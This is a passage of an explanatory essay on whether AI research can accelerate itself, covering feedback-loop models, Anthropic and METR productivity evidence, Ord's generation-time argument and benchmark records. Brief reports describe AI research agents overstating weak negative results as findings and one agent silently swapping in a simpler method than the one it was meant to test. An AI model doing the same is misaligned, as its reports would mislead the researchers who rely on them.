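Dividing by A shows that the proportional growth rate varies as A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent 1+λ−β is 1.2, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long. The difference compounds. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

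| | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

With an exponent of 1.2, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. That is physically impossible, so the equation must fail at some point, though perhaps only after many doublings. With an exponent of 0.8, efficiency keeps rising forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

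The exponent is above 1 whenever the return to research (λ/β) is above 1. Several estimates of this return for software are close to 1, so it is unclear whether even full automation would set off an acceleration.

At present AI does only part of the research. If one percent more AI labour raises total effort by s percent, the exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Under full automation, s is 1 and the exponent is 1.2, so the field would accelerate. If s is 0.5, the exponent falls to 0.9 and the field slows down. It would accelerate only if s were above two thirds.

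### The 15 percent threshold

Extra copies of the same AI are only one source of effort, because a more capable model also does better research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put capability into the loop. Let e be the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and c the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. A one percent gain in efficiency then raises effort by e × c percent, which takes the place of s in the exponent. If human labour, chips and data stay the same, progress accelerates by itself when

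(λ/β) × e × c > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each additional point multiplies capability by the same factor. In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, which makes c about 6.5 (4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). This assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does, which may be wrong if the benefits of an algorithm depend on scale. They set the return to research at 1. The remaining factor, e, must then exceed 1/6.5, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

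At these values, gaining one ECI point takes about 15 percent more efficiency, and with a return of 1, research effort has to grow by the same percentage to keep up the pace. The next point arrives sooner if each new point adds more than 15 percent to research effort, and later if it adds less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would have kept up the pace if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

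Nobody has measured e directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16 points that separate Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity in a survey for the system card (the safety and capability report) of Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

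How far below depends on the return to research, which is itself uncertain:

| Return to research | Effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop if each point adds 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.13 |

The last column multiplies the three factors, so a value above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. A return of 2 is plausible. If effort triples each year and efficiency grows tenfold, as Anson Ho estimates, the return is 2.1, and the reported gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

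The better reason to doubt that the loop already sustains itself is that the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI had the same effect as making staff work about 1.55 times as fast. Over 16 points, that is less than 3 percent a point, and the return to research would have to be 5.6 to compensate for the smaller gain. Research also needs compute for experiments, so faster staff do not raise research effort in proportion. If labour has a weight of one third, even a real fourfold gain in labour raises effort only about 1.6-fold, which is again about 3 percent a point.

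An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first 12 points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last four. The average gain is still 9 percent a point, but each of the first 12 points added 3 percent and each of the last four added 28 percent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has in fact been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

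### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

The loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses, which Cunningham and colleagues separate from the broader abilities that produce most economic value. Models might therefore improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and speeding up training, where a computer can check the results, while improving no faster at work whose quality is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. The acceleration could still spread if, for example, an agent trying to raise benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost any task.

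AI may also speed up only some parts of its own development. Suppose that out of every 100 operations in a training run, 80 go to a process that AI can improve and 20 to one that it cannot. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 28 operations, a 3.6-fold gain. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 20.8, only a 1.35-fold gain, and further work on that process can never bring the total below 20. Progress would be rapid at first and then nearly stop, unless AI began to improve the second process as well.

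Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a different way. His model compares three quantities: how much research productivity a gain in capability could add (a), the fraction of that added productivity that remains after testing, review and the building of the next system (χ), and the rate at which further progress gets harder (σ). If χa/σ is above 1, small improvements amplify each other from one generation of AI to the next. As researchers approach the limit of what their current methods can achieve, σ rises without bound and the ratio falls below 1 again. Progress does accelerate until then, and a new kind of method may extend the acceleration.

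Burtsev also shows why looking at one company's loop isn't enough to tell whether an acceleration could be sustained. Suppose two companies learn from each other, and each gets 0.7 of the improvement needed to sustain an acceleration from its own gains and 0.4 from the other company's. Neither could sustain it alone, but together their loop has a strength of 1.1, above the required 1. By the same reasoning, a company that kept its discoveries secret would weaken the loop for everyone else.

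### The loop through revenue

Companies can also sell better models and spend the income on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model includes this economic loop, which could accelerate progress even if AI did no research. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on training compute. With c at 6.5, its progress would accelerate if each ECI point raised revenue by more than about 15 percent.

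AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's data, Anthropic's own version of the ECI was rising by about 15.5 points a year before its recent speed-up. If revenue triples while the ECI rises 15.5 points, revenue grows about 7 percent per point, half of what the economic loop would need on its own.

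But the strengths of the two loops add together. The revenue loop has a strength of 0.46 at 7 percent a point, and the research loop has a strength of 0.56 at the self-reported 9 percent. The sum is 1.02, slightly above the threshold of 1, even before counting the experiments and AI labour that the extra revenue would buy. Both figures are generous. The first is calculated as if better models caused all the growth in revenue, although some of it came from customers who were late to adopt existing models. The second depends on the doubtful fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet calibrated this version of their model, so it is unclear whether the combined strength is above or below 1.

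The economic loop is slower than the research loop because data centres and power stations take years to build. It also depends on customers finding uses for better models. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. So far investors have paid for much of the growth in compute, expecting revenue that has yet to arrive.

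### AI's share of the work

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much research AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's R&D Automation Index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

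Anthropic based the ratings on internal documents such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI-generated work risks error. The trend is probably real, since a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is hard to explain by lenient rating alone, but the exact share is much less certain.

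In September 2026, OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration*. It wrote that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The same month, Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and saw no upward trend.

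The share of research work that AI does also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI helps with the rest too, but people have become the slow part of the process. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study in which agents worked more total hours than staff for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that staff directed were working six times as many hours as the staff. Yet these agents spend about 80 percent of each session waiting for a person's instructions or approval. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* similarly reports that human review became the constraint in programming once AI wrote most of the code. In Burtsev's terms, χ is well below 1, and a company could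 strengthen the loop by improving its review process, even if its models stayed the same.

### What surveys and trials show

Most estimates of how much AI speeds people up come from asking them, which is unreliable. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects speed in 2026, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

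In a later METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best unreleased model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

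In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey of the company's staff for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Anthropic had used the survey in an argument about risk, so an error in either direction would matter.

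Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. This is not an eightfold gain in research, because people write more code when it takes less effort, including code they would not have bothered to write before. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His argument depends on the extra code being about as useful as the old, which the count doesn't measure.

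### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's team interviewed roughly 15 employees and saw data on computing power, staffing and models that Anthropic had not released. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

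*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several reasons for caution. The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. The starting date also matters. In Anthropic's earlier data, which ended with Mythos Preview, counting the speed-up from Opus 4.5 gave a factor of 1.86, while counting it from the next model, Opus 4.6, gave 4.28. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

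Some of the speed-up may be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check, because those are the tasks in the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which would make it a better guide to the research loop but a worse one to general ability.

A simple calculation also suggests that the index may overstate the change. Suppose that Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout and that its algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year. Effective compute then grew 15-fold a year. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress 1.9 times as fast means growth of 15^1.9, or about 172-fold a year. Compute supplies a factor of 5, so efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold a year instead of threefold. At METR's lower figure of 1.3,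 efficiency would have to grow only about sevenfold. Sevenfold growth is much easier to believe, unless part of the recent gain came from heavier training on the kinds of tasks in the index, which raises scores without a matching rise in efficiency elsewhere.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this number very uncertain and thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the number because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret what they saw. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies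 a roadmap for going faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the most important number in the debate.

Even if the number is right, it does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing too. Agents run on chips, and a company that buys many more chips for its agents can get a large one-time gain from a loop whose strength is well below 1. Burtsev argues more generally that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop. Such a loop may start too slowly for anyone to notice, and money and people can produce rapid progress while the loop is weak.

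METR's finding is strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot usefully contribute to its own improvement. METR also saw no sign of a limit in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment.

### Open-ended research

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly as an assistant. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to manage a whole project. The study gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further money for experiments to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original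 papers then reviewed the AI-written versions.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

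Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the faults were not subtle, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of them again. Some also appeared in an earlier test with weaker models. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a group of agents attempt four research projects, and three of the projects failed. In one of these, training was slow, so the agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one.

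These results are more consistent with METR's picture than they may seem. Agents that can do the engineering save researchers a great deal of time, but people still choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed. The loop can therefore speed up progress noticeably while still depending on people. If human judgement becomes the scarce input, more AI labour will add less and less to research effort, and e will fall.

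Whether that happens depends on how soon AI acquires such judgement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Models from 2025 chose better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. Making one such choice is easier than running a project for a week, but the ability seems to be improving. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment could put fully automated AI research less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on scores for tasks with clear answers, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed at deciding what would count as an answer.

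## How the length of each research cycle limits acceleration

When AI does all the research, its capability can become infinite by a definite date in the usual equations. These equations treat progress as continuous, so every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a better model cannot help with research until it has been designed, trained, tested and deployed. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay makes a rise to infinity much harder to achieve than the equations suggest.

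The equations presumably fail before that date, but the delay also limits how fast progress can get in the meantime.

### Generation time and doubling time

Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He borrows the term from the study of populations, where it is roughly the average age of parents at the birth of their children. For AI, it runs from the moment a model starts to help with research to the moment its improved successor does. If T_n is the length of the nth cycle, the first n cycles end at

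t_n = T₁ + T₂ + … + T_n.

A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away forms a similar feedback loop. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but its volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. A continuous equation describes this well enough, but it may describe AI development badly because a single step in that loop can take months or years.

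Forecasters more often quote a doubling time, which also depends on how much each cycle achieves. With C_n for capability after n cycles, the doubling time is

D_n = T_n / log₂(C_n / C_{n−1}).

A research cycle that doubles capability in one month and one that quadruples it in two months both have a doubling time of one month. But only the length of each cycle, or generation time, determines whether capability can reach infinity.

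### When infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time

Mathematicians say that a quantity has a singularity if it goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that capability has one exactly when two conditions both hold:

- The cycle lengths add up to a finite number: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞.
- The gains add up to infinity: (C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + (C₃ − C₂) + … = ∞.

Each cycle adds only a finite amount of capability, so reaching infinite capability in a finite time requires infinitely many cycles that all fit into that time. The gains must also add up to infinity, which they don't if they shrink too fast. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for example, never total more than 20. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level within that time.

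Suppose that every cycle takes a year and adds the square of the current capability, so that C_{n+1} = C_n + C_n². The continuous version of this rule, dC/dt = C², starts at 1 and reaches infinity after exactly one year. With yearly cycles, capability has only doubled by then:

| End of year | Capability | Doubling time during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months |
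| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 1.1 months |

Capability does not reach a singularity within five years, even though its doubling time falls towards zero, because only five cycles fit into that period and capability is finite after each one. The same holds if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Cycles that shrink towards zero may also fail the first condition. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second 1/2 of a year, the third 1/3 of a year, and so on. The first ten cycles take 2.9 years, the first thousand 7.5 years and the first million 14.4 years. By then a cycle lasts about 32 seconds, but each tenfold increase in the number of cycles still takes another 2.3 years. The total time grows without limit, so capability never reaches infinity. If the nth cycle took 1/n² years, the cycles would be short enough, since together they would take only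 about 1.64 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work Ord describes, similarly found that a quadratic speed-up of the machines doing the research would produce a singularity and a linear one would not.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose that computing speed doubles in two years under Moore's law, and that AI then takes over the work of keeping the law going. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

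2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The tenth doubling would end less than two days before the singularity. Ord finds the model instructive but impractical. Sustaining Moore's law has required ever more researchers and capital, chips have physical limits, and factories need time to produce each new generation of chips, no matter how fast the chip designers think.

### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

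Growth is exponential if its percentage rate is constant, faster than exponential if that rate eventually rises above every fixed level, and singular if the growing quantity reaches infinity by a finite date. Ord shows that when each research cycle takes time, growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. The two are easy to confuse because, in equations where progress depends on a power of capability, any exponent above 1 produces both.

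Even without a minimum cycle length, capability can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date, as it does if dC/dt = C·log C. This equation could apply if C stands for the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Such cases are rare exceptions in continuous models, but with a minimum cycle length, all growth that is faster than exponential stays finite at every date.

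One of Ord's examples is a system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in the first year, but it would never reach infinity. Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity.

Whether a loop has a singularity can also be a poor guide to how fast it improves. To show how sharp the dividing line is, Ord compares two imaginary loops. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Capability starts at 1, rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and has 620 digits after about two years and one month, yet this loop has no singularity. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This loop reaches a singularity, but only after about 100 years, and capability rises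 by just 69 units in the first 50.

The theorem shows that a minimum cycle length rules out an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, but it doesn't rule out one in Chalmers's weaker sense. Even a minimum of one second would prevent a singularity but still allow more than 31 million cycles a year. A critic who expects cycle length to keep progress slow has to show both that cycles will stay long and that no single cycle will bring much progress.

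Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, companies would get a decade of progress every year. He thinks this could already be dangerous, so he does not offer his result as reassurance.

### What sets the shortest cycle

The loops that could improve AI run at very different speeds. Ord roughly estimates that developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, while designing a better pre-training process takes months. An agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. But he expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, as when an agent keeps rewriting its scaffold around the same model.

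Training is one of the main delays, and faster progress could make it much shorter. The formula behind Epoch AI's nine-month limit on training runs implies that the best length would fall below two months if chips and methods together became 1,000 times as effective each year. But a shorter run on the same chips uses less compute, so more of the improvement would have to come from better methods. A run also takes some time however many chips a company has, because its many updates to the network have to happen one after another.

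Other parts of the cycle may be harder to shorten. Developers have to test a new model, and some experiments have to finish before anyone can plan the next ones. People also add delays. At Anthropic, agents spend most of their time waiting for people. Letting AI make the decisions people now make could remove much of the wait, but it would also remove the human check.

A minimum length may have little effect until late in an acceleration. Suppose that each cycle doubles capability, that the first takes a year, and that each later one is 10 percent shorter than the last. Without a minimum, infinitely many cycles fit into ten years, so capability becomes infinite by then. If no cycle can take less than a month, the minimum has no effect for the first 9.2 years, during which capability rises 17-million-fold. After that, capability doubles every month, which is extremely fast but still exponential,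 so it never becomes infinite.

Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would go through roughly four stages. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then becomes faster than exponential as automation shortens the research cycles. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Progress finally levels off as the machines approach some limit on capability. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, progress at the minimum cycle length would only be linear.

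Nobody yet knows what the minimum is. Ord's figures are estimates, and he suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

### Delay in two other models

Nobody appears to have published a direct objection to Ord's argument, which came out at the end of August 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, cite him and reach the same conclusion for Jones's equation. They assume that AI does all the research but that a gain in efficiency adds to research effort only after a fixed delay D:

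dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [k · A(t−D)]^λ,

where c and k are constants. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on efficiency now, while the amount of AI labour depends on efficiency at time t−D. Over any stretch of length D, past progress has already fixed the amount of labour, so efficiency cannot reach infinity within that stretch. The same is true of the next stretch, and of every later one.

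Growth can still be very fast with a delay. If the return to research (r = λ/β) is above 1, the logarithm of efficiency eventually grows r-fold in each period of length D. With D at three months and r at 1.386, that logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once efficiency had risen a thousandfold, it would take roughly another 6.4 months to reach a millionfold and 6.4 more to reach a trillionfold. With the same r, no delay and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, efficiency would go to infinity in under 17 months. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

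They also note that their proof does not cover systems with an additional feedback channel that has no delay. This gap in the mathematics is probably not important, since even rewriting a scaffold takes seconds.

Burtsev uses delay to answer a different question. He asks how fast the effect of a small improvement can grow as it passes through the loop again and again. In his model, delay has no influence on whether the effect grows at all, which depends only on whether χa/σ is above 1. Call this ratio R, the delay τ and the current speed of progress v. Without a delay, the effect grows at the rate vσ(R − 1), so a company could raise the rate as far as it liked by adding researchers and chips. With a delay, the rate can never exceed

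(ln R) / τ.

For example, if R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect can at most double every six months, no matter how much the company spends. Cutting the delay to three months would allow the effect to double every three months.

Li and colleagues found the same limit. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, and his ratio corresponds to the return to research in Jones's equation. The agreement suggests that the limit does not depend on the details of either model, though both assume that the delay stays fixed. If AI shortened the cycle as it improved, the limit would rise.

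Burtsev's simulations also show that a long research cycle is compatible with a very short transition from AGI to superintelligence. He assumes a delay of six months and an ultimate limit to current methods, with AGI halfway to that limit and superintelligence 80 percent of the way. Without feedback from AI to research, superintelligence arrives 72 years after AGI. With the strongest feedback he tries, it arrives in less than the six-month delay itself, because improvements from before AGI are still passing through the feedback loop. He chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the simulation is not evidence of how likely such a jump is.

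## What evidence would settle a claim of intractability

A result that refutes one claim of intractability may not affect another. For example, a jump in test scores counts against the claim that AI has stopped improving, but not against the claim that each improvement takes more resources than the last.

| Claim | What to expect if it is true | What would refute it | What would leave it untouched |
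|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem rules out human-level AI | Nobody finds a case that meets the assumptions and breaks the conclusion | Such a case, or a faulty step in the proof | Success by a method the theorem doesn't cover |
| AI has reached a plateau | Capability stays level while compute and research effort grow | Clear gains on tests run the same way each time | A slowdown after the inputs stop growing |
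| Returns are diminishing | Each one percent gain in efficiency takes more effort | A level or falling cost over many doublings | New records from bigger budgets |
| Compute limits research | Extra researchers or AI agents add little on the same chips | Much faster research with no more compute for experiments | Fast progress while compute grows |
| AI cannot sustain its own acceleration | Progress slows once outside inputs stop growing | Progress speeds up with staff, chips and other outside inputs held constant | Faster progress while spending rises |

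Whether a proof is valid depends on its steps. Guerzhoy substituted photographs for human behaviour in the argument for the Ingenia Theorem and showed that the argument fails. He could have done this if no chatbot had ever existed, and a decade of disappointing chatbots would not repair the proof.

Settling the other claims requires measurements that few people have made. METR's cost estimates from the NanoGPT contest are the right kind of evidence on diminishing returns, but to settle the question they would have to cover many more doublings on larger models.

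Evidence on the compute limit is mixed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. But the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Forethought's Tom Davidson finds this persuasive against the simplest models of a compute limit, but less persuasive if researchers need experiments close to full size.

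### Stalled progress and stalled inputs

If the best models stopped improving next year, how much that supported a claim of intractability would depend on the reason. Scores on Ho and colleagues' scale rose by 0.55 a year, and they estimate that better algorithms alone would have produced a rise of about 0.3 if training compute had stayed fixed. So if companies could no longer pay for larger training runs, progress would slow by almost half even if research stayed as productive as ever, and it could recover when the money returned.

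If compute kept growing at its previous pace but scores levelled off, developers would be spending more without getting better results. That would be a real plateau, and it would support a claim that improving machine intelligence is intractable in practice.

The evidence is hardest to interpret when compute and scores both stop rising. Researchers might have run out of ideas, or they might have found better algorithms that work only in larger runs. A single larger run could help to tell these apart. If it raised scores much more than a similar increase in compute used to, researchers had probably already found better algorithms.

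Outsiders could easily mistake one kind of stall for another. Ho and colleagues' estimates of progress at fixed compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, and Cunningham and colleagues note that there is little data on the training compute of models since 2024.

### Plateau claims and the results of 2025 and 2026

Companies kept increasing their inputs through 2025 and 2026, which made those years a fair test of 2025 predictions that AI was about to level off. The predictions were wrong on every measure considered here.

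The broadest of these measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues' trend is about 13 ECI points a year if we use the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to convert between the scales. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a rise of nearly 16 points a year. This shows that progress continued over that period, though two models are too few to show that it sped up.

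Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, was among the most difficult tests available. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98 percent.

The ARC Prize foundation runs a series of tests that François Chollet started. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static visual puzzles. The best models scored below 10 percent when it was released in March 2025, and Google reported 77 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but ARC Prize's best verified result for an AI model at release was 0.5 percent.

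To compare models fairly, ARC Prize connects them to the games through the same software, called the Standard harness, which lets each model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on this harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### What benchmark gains cannot show

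The harness can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize also tested Astra on a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 percent on this harness, and 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none. The lower score was still 34 points above Astra's best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

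The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it, like others, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. A success on any fair harness is enough to refute the claim that no AI can master these games, but measuring the pace of progress requires keeping the harness the same.

Tests also change. Epoch AI replaced the FrontierMath problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of the whole collection, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5 and 98 percent come from different versions. But the corrections can explain only part of the gain, because a perfect model would still have scored about 58 percent if 42 percent of the old Tier 4 answers had been wrong.

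The speed of progress is harder to judge than its direction. A benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve, so it can rise sharply while capability rises steadily. Ho and colleagues asked whether their combined score could give a more reliable warning of acceleration. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 2.6 (1/0.38), which would raise a 20 percent probability to about 40 percent.

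On the real data, the method detected that progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024. This was shortly before reasoning models appeared, and companies' spending was growing throughout, so the speedup is not evidence that AI was accelerating its own progress.

Developers may train models on tasks close to those in a test, or the answers may leak into the training data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that evaluations drawn from public sources could exaggerate AI's research ability for this reason. Hidden test problems prevent a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar problems. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim Astra is an AGI.

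A high score may also cost too much to be useful. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so 100 completed games would cost under $1,800. But these figures are a poor guide to future prices. Astra's run on the other harness did better and cost less, about $19,000.

### The forecasting record

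Optimists about AI have long made predictions with deadlines. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, and he was wrong by decades.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a recent example. As Josephson summarises it, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence within a few years. Its writers later judged that progress in 2025, on the measures they had quantified, was about two thirds as fast as they had predicted. Their most dramatic predictions are for 2027, so nobody can check those yet.

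Cautious forecasters have also done badly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people with outstanding forecasting records gave it 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

Extrapolating a trend doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Ho and colleagues show that a straight line drawn through the best models in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They picked that date, just before reasoning models arrived, because it was the worst possible one for the forecast.

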